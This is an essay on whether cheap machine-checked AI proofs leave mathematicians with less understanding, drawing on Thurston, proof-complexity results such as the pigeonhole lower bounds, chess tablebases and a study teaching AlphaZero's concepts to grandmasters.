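# Cheap machine proofs and human understanding: whether a field loses insight, and how to measure it

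## What a proof gives a field besides certainty

A mathematical proof shows that a statement follows from others that mathematicians already accept. For most of the subject's history, nobody could prove a new theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true, so a field that gained a theorem usually gained an explanation too. Now an AI system can search for a proof of a hard statement and write it in a language that a second program checks line by line. The resulting theorem may be as certain as any in the textbooks, even though no person can explain why it is true.

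An AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, appeared in November 2026. Two groups that maintain the proof-checking software declared it correct within a day, although it came with no explanation in ordinary language, Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true", said the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026). Such a proof lacks nothing if its only purpose is to establish truth, but if mathematicians also get something from proofs that they need for further work, cheap machine proofs could leave a field with more theorems and less ability to use them.

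### What a checking program checks

About a century ago the German mathematician David Hilbert defined proof in a way that leaves the reader out. In the version that Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives, a proof is a sequence of formal statements. Each one must either belong to a fixed set of axioms or follow from two earlier entries: some statement A, and the statement that A implies the new one. A single step takes three lines:

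1. 12 is divisible by 4.
2. If 12 is divisible by 4, then 12 is even.
3. 12 is even.

Line 1 has the same form as the "if" half of line 2, so line 3 may repeat the "then" half. Checking this step doesn't require knowing what "divisible" and "even" mean. A formal proof consists entirely of mechanical steps like this, written in a fully specified logical language, so a program can check them all.

A proof assistant is software in which people, and now AI systems, write and check formal proofs. The most popular is Lean, where the general form of the step above fits on one line:

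`example (A B : Prop) (h₁ : A) (h₂ : A → B) : B := h₂ h₁`

Here h₁ stands for a proof of A and h₂ for a proof that A implies B, and applying h₂ to h₁ gives a proof of B. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks every such inference. Users have to trust the kernel but not the person or program that wrote the proof, because the kernel rejects a bad step from any source. Mathlib, a shared library that Lean's users write and review together, supplies definitions and theorems from a large part of existing mathematics, so users don't have to start from bare axioms. Formalization is the work of translating an ordinary statement or argument into this machine-checkable form.

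The proofs in journals and textbooks are looser than formal proofs. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, describe them as often incomplete, full of tacit assumptions and often marred by small mistakes. Mathematicians can still check these proofs because they can understand them. Such proofs are surveyable, meaning that a competent person can read and understand them. Formal proofs can be surveyable too. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, points to proof languages designed to be legible, though he concedes that the great majority of formal proofs are not.

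Even the certainty depends partly on human understanding. The kernel confirms that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but someone who understands the definitions still has to judge whether the statement means what mathematicians intended (its statement fidelity).

### What it is to understand a theorem

The numbers 5 and 13 are both sums of two squares, 2² + 1² and 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is again a sum of two squares, and in two ways: 7² + 4² and 8² + 1². Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, sets out two proofs that such a product is always a sum of two squares. One multiplies out brackets and rearranges:

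(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone with school algebra can check this, but it doesn't explain why the result is true. The other proof uses the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. The norm is N(a + bi) = a² + b², so the sums of two squares are exactly the norms. A short calculation shows that N(αβ) = N(α)N(β). The product of two sums of two squares is therefore a norm, and so a sum of two squares.

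A reader who understands the argument about norms can use it to explain other facts. For example, 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways because replacing 3 + 2i by 3 − 2i, which has the same norm, changes the product with 2 + i from 4 + 7i to 8 − i. Numbers of the form a² + 2b² are the norms of a + b√−2, so their products also have that form. Someone who has only checked the algebra is just as certain of the theorem but has little reason to expect either fact.

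Avigad bases his account of understanding on this kind of difference. He holds that understanding a proof means being able to justify each step, and also to find the proof and others like it. He quotes Henri Poincaré, who observed in 1908 that most readers do not think they have understood a proof until they see why its steps come in one order rather than another.

The best-known statement of what follows for mathematics as a whole is the topologist William Thurston's essay *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1993), printed in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* in 1994. Thurston wrote that mathematicians' work is "finding ways for people to understand and think about mathematics", and he rejected the picture of them as producers of theorems. He noticed that people new to computers print out the first 10,000 primes and then discover that they did not want the list. He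 also described seven ways to think of a derivative, including as a slope, a speed, the best linear approximation and the view through an ever stronger microscope. A mathematician needs several of them, but the differences start to disappear once somebody writes down precise formal definitions. The essay is testimony from one exceptional practitioner, and it is better evidence of what mathematicians value than of what happens to a field that lacks such understanding. People still turn to it. Bessis, for example, opens *The fall of the theorem economy*, an essay on AI and mathematics, with a line of Thurston's.

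Thurston held that mathematical knowledge exists in the minds and social fabric of a community, and that documents support it. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) develops a similar idea into three requirements for science in general. Comprehension is the ability to explain a result's claims, assumptions, methods and limitations. Critical assessment is the ability to challenge the result and, if necessary, reject it. Capability retention is a community's ability to keep using the necessary skills without depending wholly on a particular AI system.

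The two-squares theorem illustrates the difference between comprehension, critical assessment and capability retention. Explaining the norm argument takes comprehension. If a colleague proposes the same theorem for sums of three squares, it takes critical assessment to ask what would replace the norm, and to find that 3 and 5 are sums of three squares (counting 0²) but their product, 15, is not. Capability retention means that somebody can still rebuild the argument with pencil and paper thirty years from now.

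Heidari and Mohseni ask that the human members of the community hold all of this collectively and pass it on to new members, so no one person has to hold it all. They think people can often still comprehend AI-generated results, but that over-reliance on AI more readily weakens the other two abilities. They argue for this difference but do not measure it.

### What a field uses understanding for

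Mathematicians have relied on understanding to catch errors. In Thurston's experience, people are poor at checking formal correctness but quite good at sensing where an argument might be weak. His example was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts came to believe because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. A proof assistant's kernel now does much of this checking, and does it better. But it does not check whether the definitions are right, and Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, cite the geometer Yuri Manin's view that this is usually the hardest part of checking a proof.

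Understanding also lets people apply a method to new problems. Avigad reports that number theorists say Bernhard Riemann's use of complex analysis to study the zeta function enabled Jacques Hadamard and Charles de la Vallée Poussin to prove the prime number theorem in 1896. Riemann left them largely a definition and some properties, which they could use because they understood them.

Mathematicians also have to choose what to prove. A kernel checks only whether a proof is correct, so it will accept a theorem that has no bearing on the rest of mathematics. Weatherall and Wolfson argue that mathematicians choose questions by drawing on their understanding of earlier answers, including mistaken ones. Poincaré's founding paper on algebraic topology, *Analysis Situs* (1895), contained many errors, and he followed it with five supplements. In the second he stated a false criterion for recognizing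 a three-dimensional sphere. In the fifth he refuted it with a counterexample and posed what became the Poincaré conjecture, on which topologists worked for about a century. Weatherall and Wolfson chose their cases because they were famous, and none of them is an error that led nowhere. Still, nobody could have learned from Poincaré's mistake without following his reasoning.

Teaching depends most directly on understanding. Thurston estimated that one specialist can often explain a new proof to another in minutes and to a seminar in an hour, while a paper on it takes hours or days to read. The shorter times require a speaker who understands the idea and listeners who share the background.

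Explanation matters least when a theorem is being applied. People sometimes want a validated theorem only to quote and rely on it, as Thurston acknowledged, and an unexplained theorem serves that purpose well. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works. Heidari and Mohseni, who cite this example, accept that people may use a treatment that works while researchers are still trying to explain it. Asterisk's *Automating Math* similarly describes how proof assistants let research collaborators build on each other's steps without fully understanding them. But users miss the explanation when their problem falls just outside the theorem's hypotheses and they have to guess which ones could be relaxed.

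### Whether an unreadable derivation is a proof

Some philosophers go further and doubt that an argument counts as a proof if nobody can take it in. The modern dispute began in 1979, when Thomas Tymoczko wrote about the four colour theorem, whose 1976 proof relied on a computer to check more cases than any person could survey. He argued that accepting the theorem commits mathematicians to "changing the sense of the underlying concept of 'proof'" (quoted in the lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind*), because knowledge of the theorem is then subject to the uncertainty of an instrument, as knowledge in the natural sciences is. Ludwig Wittgenstein had already made surveyability a central concern. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) recounts that he linked it to people's ability to recognize whether they are looking at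 the same proof again.

De Toffoli and Duede make a related objection to the AI proofs of 2026. They write that mathematicians value proofs because a proof gives a reason for belief that does not rest on testimony, since in principle anyone can check it without trusting anybody. A proof must be intelligible and shareable for this to work. Someone who doubts a proof with millions of lines of Lean can rerun the kernel or write another checker, but will learn only whether the proof passes. Heidari and Mohseni compare a mathematician who knows only that a proof passed to someone who hears a result from a reliable source.

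Philosophers began replying to Tymoczko almost at once, and De Mol's *Looking for Busy Beavers* lists replies from 1980 to 2008. The classical reply separates whether something is a proof from whether people can survey it. Paulson takes this view of a 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples, produced by a SAT solver, a program that settles large problems in elementary logic. He calls it "without doubt a mathematical proof", although people can inspect only tiny parts of it. Mathematicians already trust tens of thousands of pages of other people's work, and he asks why they should not trust some software too. He also denies that such results are all trivial. In 1989 a computer search showed that a certain finite geometry, the projective plane of order 10, does not exist. The result has major implications for combinatorics, and nobody has a surveyable proof of it.

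The two camps disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. Paulson does not claim that anyone understands the 200 terabytes, and De Toffoli and Duede would have the same complaint even if the kernel never erred. Whether to call the result a "proof" affects what journals should print and who deserves credit, but not what the community can explain.

Weatherall and Wolfson conclude that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to be useful to mathematicians. If they are right, certainty is not all that matters in a proof. They are arguing against what they call the Standard View, which holds that an ordinary proof succeeds because a corresponding formal proof exists, at least in principle. But they also note that Avigad, a leading defender of the Standard View, agrees that mathematicians want more than correctness. The view people actually defend is narrower. It holds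 that certainty is enough to make an argument a proof, and someone can accept that and still worry about understanding.

### The worry as an argument

Yu (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, predicts a "Fourth Mathematical Crisis" and gathers under that name proofs that no human can inspect, results that no one can fully read, and checking systems that themselves resist checking. That mixes trust with understanding, and a better kernel would help only with trust. The worry about understanding needs its own argument, which goes roughly like this:

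1. Cheap search finds proofs by routes that people cannot follow.
2. Such results arrive faster than people can digest them, that is, turn them into explanations that others in the field can use.
3. People stop practising the work that machines now do.
4. The field therefore loses abilities that it needs.

Some early evidence suggests that machines take different routes to a proof than humans do. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI and human proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* by the earlier results each proof cites. AI runs resembled one another nearly twice as closely as they resembled the human proofs, and AI and human proofs were more likely to diverge on propositions with more complex proofs. The comparison did not test whether anyone could follow the AI proofs, which may be readable even where they take a different route.

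*Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* forecasts that certified proofs will become abundant while human understanding and transferable methods lag "woefully" behind. This assumes that AI speeds up proving much more than explaining. Weatherall and Wolfson consider a system that also writes textbooks, gives video lectures and answers questions about its own theorems, and they allow that it could help much as a good teacher does. With such help, the backlog of verified results that nobody yet understands might stay small.

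A backlog does not by itself stop anyone practising, either. It could even lead to more practice, since mathematicians would have a great deal to explain. Practice would decline only if something turned people away from the work, most likely concerns about money and careers. Collas (2026) asks what the work will become for the next generation of researchers, and whether institutions, which have never known how to pay for the slow route to shared understanding, will keep funding it.

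The conclusion depends on the word "needs". Few researchers compute by hand what their statistical software computes, and science has adapted. Heidari and Mohseni answer that in earlier cases the understanding usually passed to other people, such as specialists, toolmakers and teachers, whom anyone could question. AI can take over both a task and its checking, leaving no human with that understanding. If they are right, we should track what the community understands rather than what its average member understands. A thousand mathematicians can forget a technique without much harm as long as fifty still use and teach it.

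### Lost, forgone and delayed understanding

When people say that a field "loses" understanding, they may mean that it no longer has understanding it once had, that it never gains understanding it would otherwise have gained, or that it gains that understanding late. Thurston's career includes an example of the first and an example of the third, and neither involved a theorem-proving machine.

His first subject was foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He proved dramatic theorems faster than he could write them up. Within a couple of years mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field, and graduate students stopped entering it. By 1993 he thought that few people understood the subject nearly as well as its researchers once had. Interesting questions remained, and he attributed the decline to papers that recorded his conclusions without the background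 needed to follow them, and to a system of credit that left newcomers little to gain. This is one man's recollection, and it involves a human prover rather than a machine, but it shows that a community can lose its understanding of a subject while the theorems remain true and in print.

Thurston proved a major theorem about the geometry of a large class of three-dimensional spaces. Colleagues soon accepted and quoted it, but few worked through the harder parts until much later. He sent lecture notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and seminar participants wrote back that a single section had taken them three weeks. This time he put most of his effort into explaining the concepts, and he held back some theorems so that others could find them. By the time of the essay, quite a few mathematicians had a working understanding of the subject.

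Forgone understanding is harder to illustrate, because nobody ever had it. Weatherall and Wolfson retell a thought experiment that the philosopher Yehuda Rav published in 1999, in which an oracle rules on the truth of any mathematical statement. Rav thought the oracle would doom mathematics, because people invent their concepts and methods while searching for proofs and would no longer have a reason to search. Thurston suspected a smaller loss of this kind around foliations. He believed neighbouring areas would have advanced much faster if mathematicians had kept working on foliations.

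The three outcomes call for different evidence. Finding lost understanding requires comparing what a community can do now with what it could do before. A delay is visible as the time between a field accepting a result and someone explaining it. Forgone understanding has no earlier state to compare against, so any estimate has to compare fields or periods where machines reached the answer first with those where they did not. A delay can also become permanent, because over time more of the people with the background to explain the result retire or move to other problems.

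## Why a cheap machine route can be hard for people to follow

The worry about machine proofs begins with the claim that machine search reaches theorems by routes people cannot follow. The comparison of proofs from Euclid did not test this claim. Logicians know a good deal about why the same fact can have a short proof in one language and an impossibly long one in another. Chess researchers have directly tested whether experts can learn ideas that a machine found on its own.

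### What the search is rewarded for

Systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learn to prove theorems by trial and error. Such a system proposes a proof, a proof assistant accepts or rejects it, and training strengthens whatever led to acceptance. Gamburd (2026) points out in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that this verdict is free and needs no human judge, which makes mathematics unusually convenient for training. The verdict doesn't depend on whether anyone could read the proof. Developers could reward readability too, but they would need a way to score it.

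In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) write that experienced mathematicians form an impression of an argument before they check it, noticing which step resolves the main difficulty, which parts are routine and what resembles earlier successes. They call this the argument's smell. A system trained only on formal correctness could produce "odorless" proofs, which look well written and pass the checker but give far less insight than a reader would expect. This is an informed opinion, and they don't measure how often it happens. Their nearest example is AlphaProof's solutions to problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which were formally correct but contained redundant or inexplicable steps.

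Machines can also try approaches that will probably fail, because each attempt takes little time. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, whom Gamburd quotes, reviewed what machines had achieved by August 2026. He found that their successes were mostly counterexamples, which they reached through wide knowledge and by exploring many approaches that people would have thought unlikely to work. A person with a month to work on a problem has to skip most of those approaches.

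One of AlphaProof's Olympiad solutions shows how strange such a step can look. The problem asks for all positive whole numbers a and b such that the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every large enough n. The only answer is a = b = 1. In *Human mathematics in the age of reasoning machines*, Venkatesh (2025) describes solving it as number theorists are trained to, by looking at remainders after division by a prime number p. After some algebra he saw that the interesting primes are those that divide ab + 1. AlphaProof went straight to remainders after division by ab + 1, which usually isn't prime, and Venkatesh doesn't know why.

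The step looked inexplicable only because the proof left out the calculation that motivates it, which a reader can reconstruct. For example, if a = 2 and b = 3, then ab + 1 = 7. At n = 5 the two numbers are 35 and 245, and 7 divides both. At n = 6 they are 67 and 731, and 7 divides neither. This pattern repeats every six steps, so the common divisor never becomes constant. In general, multiplying aⁿ + b by a gives aⁿ⁺¹ + ab. For infinitely many n, aⁿ⁺¹ leaves remainder 1 after division by ab + 1, so ab + 1 divides aⁿ⁺¹ + ab. It follows that ab + 1 divides aⁿ + b, and for suitable n it divides bⁿ + a too. At the next n, the two numbers leave the same remainders as b + 1 and a + 1. If the common divisor is constant, ab + 1 must divide both of these, which forces a = b = 1.

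### What a reader can take in

People can hold only a few things in mind at once, and mathematicians used to write proofs to suit that limit. In 1965 the logician John Robinson noted that a step in a deduction had traditionally been simple enough for a person to grasp "in a single intellectual act". He argued that a computer has no such limit, so its rules of inference could take larger steps. Venkatesh quotes this passage and then gives an example of what the idea led to.

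A group is a set with a multiplication that is associative, has an identity element and has an inverse for every element. Textbooks define it with three or four axioms. William McCune used a theorem-proving program called OTTER to show that one equation is enough:

x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u

It is easy to check that every group satisfies this equation, because z · z⁻¹ cancels, then y, then x, leaving u. The hard part is showing that anything satisfying the equation must be a group. OTTER's proof takes about thirty lines. Venkatesh prints the first three and challenges the reader to get from each to the next. A program could break the steps into smaller ones that anyone can check, but he notes that the proof would then be unmanageably long.

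Mathematicians use concepts to avoid this choice between large steps and too many steps. Suppose a village lies within one kilometre of two others, which are exactly two kilometres apart. It must be halfway between them. The concept of a Hilbert space lets analysts use the same argument for functions, by treating them as points with distances between them. Someone could prove the same fact by writing out the integrals, but they would struggle to reach a conclusion that is obvious geometrically. Venkatesh says that concepts let people "fit big arguments into our small minds". He is describing how he and his colleagues think, so this is good testimony about how mathematicians work, but we can't infer from it how much a typical reader can hold in mind.

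### Eleven pigeons and ten holes

Eleven pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only ten holes. Anyone who can count sees this at once, because 11 is more than 10. The proof is much harder in a language without numbers.

Write x(i, j) for the statement "pigeon i is in hole j". With 11 pigeons and 10 holes there are 110 such statements. A program receives the puzzle as a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of several things to be true:

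- For each pigeon i, a clause requires that it is somewhere: x(i, 1) or x(i, 2) or … or x(i, 10). This gives 11 clauses.
- For each hole j and each pair of pigeons i and k, a clause forbids sharing: not x(i, j), or not x(k, j). There are 55 pairs of pigeons and 10 holes, which gives 550 clauses.

The program has to show that the 561 clauses cannot all be true together. The standard method is resolution, the rule that Robinson adapted for machines. From "A or x" and "B or not x", the program derives "A or B", and the proof is finished when it derives a contradiction.

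With three pigeons and two holes, the proof takes ten applications of the rule. If pigeon 1 is in hole 1, then pigeons 2 and 3 must both be in hole 2, which violates a clause. Ruling out hole 1 for pigeon 1 in this way takes four applications, and ruling out hole 2 takes another four. The last two combine these results with the clause that pigeon 1 is in some hole, which gives a contradiction.

The number of cases grows quickly with more holes, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that this happens however the steps are chosen. His theorem, as stated in *Lecture 20* (Nordström and de Rezende, 2023), is that there is a constant δ > 0 such that, once n is large enough, every resolution proof for n + 1 pigeons and n holes has at least 2^(δn) steps. The theorem doesn't give a count for ten holes, but doubling the number of holes squares the bound, so the proofs soon become too long for any computer.

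Nordström and de Rezende explain why with a game devised by Pavel Pudlák. A defendant claims to have fitted all the pigeons in. A forgetful prosecutor asks questions such as "is pigeon 4 in hole 7?", writes down the answers and may cross some out later. The prosecutor follows an instruction book with one page for each set of notes that could arise. Any resolution proof can be turned into such a book, and the number of pages is roughly proportional to the number of steps in the proof. So if every book that guarantees a conviction must be huge, every proof must be long.

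The defendant's best tactic is to assign n/4 pigeons to holes at random before the trial. For each remaining pigeon, the defendant answers "no" until the notes rule out half the holes, then picks a hole. To force a contradiction, the prosecutor must at some point hold detailed notes on n/4 particular pigeons. Each such set of notes fits only a tiny fraction of the random assignments, so the book needs exponentially many pages to cover them all. A prosecutor who could ask "how many pigeons are in the first five holes?" would need far fewer pages, but a resolution clause can refer only to particular pigeons in particular holes.

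Stephen Cook got around the problem in 1976, in *A short proof of the pigeon hole principle using extended resolution*. Extended resolution uses the same rule but also lets the prover define new statements. The trick is to remove one pigeon and one hole. If any of the first ten pigeons is in hole 10, move it to the hole that pigeon 11 occupies, and leave the others where they are. Now pigeon 11 and hole 10 can go, and ten pigeons are left in nine holes, still with no sharing. The new statement "pigeon i is now in hole j" has this definition:

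y(i, j) means x(i, j), or else both x(i, 10) and x(11, j)

Repeating the trick eventually leaves two pigeons in one hole, which is impossible. For eleven pigeons this takes 330 definitions, 90 for the first reduction and fewer for each later one. According to Grosof, Zhang and Heule (2022), in *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle*, the length of Cook's proof grows like n⁴, where n is the number of holes, so doubling n multiplies the length by about 16. They reduced this growth to n³ with a recursive construction they worked out by hand.

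A richer language can also shorten the proof, as new names do. *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle* (Buss, 1987) shows that ordinary textbook propositional logic also has proofs of manageable length, because a line can be any formula, not just a list of alternatives.

The example partly supports the worry. Cook's short proof had been in print for more than forty years when Grosof and colleagues reported that most solvers still take exponential time on the puzzle, although some specialized techniques do better. A solver that succeeds by checking cases produces a correct proof that nobody would want to read. Even the short proof can be obscure, because someone given only the 330 definitions, without the remark about moving a pigeon, would have trouble seeing what they were for.

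### What lemmas save

A lemma is a result that a mathematician proves once and then reuses. Suppose domino 0 in a long row falls, and every domino that falls knocks over the next. Without lemmas, proving that domino 1,024 falls takes 1,024 applications of the rule. A shorter proof first shows that any falling domino also brings down the one two places further on. Applying that lemma twice proves the same for four places, applying the new lemma twice proves it for eight, and so on. With ten lemmas, the proof reaches domino 1,024 in about twenty steps, and with twenty lemmas it gets past domino 1,000,000 in about forty.

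Logicians call the use of a lemma a cut. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved that any proof in standard first-order logic can be rewritten without cuts, so lemmas never add to what is provable. But removing them can lengthen a proof enormously. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found families of theorems that have short proofs with lemmas, but whose proofs without lemmas grow in length like a tower of powers: 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and then a number with 19,729 digits.

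Concepts shorten proofs in a similar way. The topologist Friedhelm Waldhausen once apologized for the abstract language in a paper. He invited readers, in a passage Venkatesh quotes, to pick one of the main theorems, rewrite its whole proof without the abstract terms and try to explain it to someone.

Yu suggests that AI provers may be producing proofs that are hard to compress, with no hierarchy of lemmas and key insights for people to summarize. Yu argues that each low-level step can be logically indispensable, so cutting any of them may break the machine check. But another proof of the same theorem may not need that step, and the first proof a search finds may not be the shortest. Measurements are needed to tell whether AI proofs compress worse than human ones, and Yu offers none.

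### Whose concepts a search would find

These results about length give some reason for optimism. A search with limited computing power will fail on hard problems unless it finds definitions and lemmas that shorten the work. A successful machine proof of a deep theorem should then contain ideas that people might be able to learn.

The number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed what he calls the AlphaZero Test, after the program that taught itself chess without studying human games. As Gamburd describes it, the tester gives a prover no outside data or theory, states the Ramanujan conjecture and asks whether it is true. The conjecture, from 1916, limits the size of the coefficients in a certain infinite series. Pierre Deligne's proof in the 1970s relied on decades of work in algebraic geometry. Sarnak predicts that the prover will fail, because theorems like this one depend on mathematical theories.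 If he is wrong, he says, mathematicians will know that important statements are true without understanding why.

That is an opinion about an experiment, and its last part doesn't quite follow. A machine that proved the conjecture from scratch might have built its own theory in the process, which people could then study. It is harder to know whether the theory's concepts would suit human readers.

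Venkatesh likes to work with primes because division still makes sense for remainders modulo a prime, so he can reuse what he learned at school. With a composite modulus such as ab + 1, division often fails, and he finds it a strain to keep track of when. He points out that AlphaProof has different limits of time and memory, so there's no particular reason to expect it to favor primes.

People may also have less reason to invent concepts when a machine can easily do the computation. Venkatesh and his co-authors once developed an elaborate set of concepts to decide whether a single sign was plus or minus. He likes the concepts, but they would not have made the effort if a machine could have found the sign.

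Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, is more pessimistic about mathematics in general. He thinks proofs built from widely useful concepts have sufficed so far because mathematicians have studied only rather limited kinds of mathematics. In other kinds, he argues, proofs can be arbitrarily long and have almost no meaningful structure. Haken's theorem shows that such lengths do occur when the language is fixed. But Cook's proof shows that one good definition can remove the difficulty, and nobody knows in advance which theorems have such a definition.

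The need to find concepts is probably weakest for problems of middling size. If a computer can finish a case check in an hour, it can complete the proof without an idea that would make the check unnecessary, even though the record of that hour may be longer than anyone could read in a lifetime. Unreadable proofs should therefore be most common where brute force is feasible, and that range grows as computing gets cheaper.

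### Chess endings solved by table

Computers have given perfect but unexplained answers for some chess endgames since the 1970s. To build an endgame tablebase, a program lists every possible position with a given small set of pieces and marks the checkmates. It then works backwards, marking the positions from which a player can force a checkmate, until it finds no more. The finished table gives a best move for every position it covers, but it contains no plans or principles that explain the moves.

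Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, made such a table for queen against rook. Strong players thought this ending was an easy win for the queen. In 1978 the grandmaster Walter Browne, a US champion, tried to win it against Thompson's chess machine Belle, which defended from the table. He had 50 moves, because the rules let a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Rubery recounts in *Mark Rubery Chess* that Browne failed. He prepared better for a rematch and won the rook on move 50.

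Other players besides Browne struggled with the ending. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes top players at a tournament in New Jersey who called it quite easy and then failed repeatedly. That account dates the events to the early 1980s, but Chessprogramming wiki's *Thompson's Databases* lists an article on queen against rook from January 1979, which fits Rubery's date better.

Two games by one player are weak evidence, and they test play under pressure as well as understanding. But they show that an expert can know the correct verdict and have good general principles, and still fail to win against a defence on which those principles had never been tested. Rubery thinks the ending usually looks easy because human defenders don't know how to make it difficult. The rematch suggests that study helped. Players have since found some patterns in the table's moves, and Rubery cites the grandmaster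 John Nunn on a "third-rank defence" that has particular practical value.

Some lines in larger tables seem to offer much less to learn. In the six-piece ending of rook and knight against two knights, Thompson found a win that takes 262 moves with best play. The chess writer Tim Krabbé, a former championship player, played through it and concluded that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than a beginner. Nobody has shown whether those 262 moves follow a plan a person could learn.

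### Teaching a machine's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a better analogue of an AI prover than a tablebase is, because it can't store an answer for every position and has to generalize. It combines a search through possible moves with a neural network that Google DeepMind trained by having it play against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted from the network's internal activity, although its training included no human games. This is evidence that efficient search finds some of the concepts people use. However, the method mostly tests for concepts people already have, so it provides little evidence about any others the network may use.

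Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for the rest. They treated a concept as a direction v in the space of the network's internal activity, so that multiplying v with the activity z in a position gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. For each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered. They then looked for the simplest v that scored the chosen line at least as high at every move t:

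v · z(chosen, t) ≥ v · z(worse, t)

The researchers reversed the inequality for concepts that a good plan limits. To find advanced concepts, they used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed the next two filters. The first kept only concepts that could be taught to another network, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the teacher's move in fewer than 20% of the test positions. This student trained on examples of the concept and then had to improve on examples it had not seen. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept only concepts that could be reproduced better with patterns from AlphaZero's own games than with patterns from human games, and it removed 27.1% of the remainder.

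Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
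|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and together they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to solving just under half. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level for 3 and fell for 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, these counts require a standard error of at least 0.32. At 0.32, the gain is still 2.7 standard errors above zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the evidence is weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

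Apart from chance, the players may also have improved because the first stage taught them to look for odd moves in general. The researchers acknowledge this, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to it. The experiment with the student network had a control in which the network trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but the experiment with the grandmasters had no such control. The researchers call their work a proof of concept, and that seems right. The filters also limit how far the result applies to proofs. It shows that top experts can learn some machine concepts that were chosen for being teachable, but it is weak evidence about the much larger number that the filters removed, some of which were already familiar or applied to only one position.

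One concept that a grandmaster did seem to learn shows how such an idea can be both simple and unnatural. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four after it.

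Another concept did not transfer. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move in a position where space mattered more than a missing pawn. After the lesson, the grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move in a similar position because Black could keep the extra material. Players in the last stage often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another. The researchers suspect that players fell back on familiar strategies even when they had learned the new idea.

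The grandmasters had to learn from examples because the researchers had no adequate words for what they were teaching. The researchers describe one concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that any such label oversimplifies. Go players also picked up new ideas by studying AI games, without anyone explaining them. A world champion can learn a lot from a dozen examples, but a player who learns an idea this way still has no name or explanation to give a student.

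## How a proof becomes shared knowledge, and where cheap proofs pile up

Like the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero, mathematicians have to put a machine's idea into words before they can teach it. The second step of the worry is that proofs will arrive faster than people can explain them. Whether that happens depends on what the explaining involves, who does it and how many hours it takes.

### Five stages from problem to textbook

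Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, identifies five stages: generation, verification, exposition, acceptance and canonicalization. He starts with the crude goal of solving as many open problems as possible, then adds requirements. Wrong proofs can appear to meet the crude goal, and mathematicians with public email addresses receive many of them, so somebody must verify the solutions. A verified proof may still be one that nobody understands, so it also needs a clear explanation. Other mathematicians must then accept the result and use it, and finally it must enter the standard theory of its subject.

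Until recently, people did nearly all the work of generating proofs. Tao cites the second round of First Proof, which tests AI systems on research problems that the contributors have solved but whose solutions they haven't posted online. Referees passed a solution from at least one of four AI systems on seven of the ten problems, and the computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Weinreich (2026) points out in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google funded the test of their own systems, and that some of the money went to research grants for the referees.

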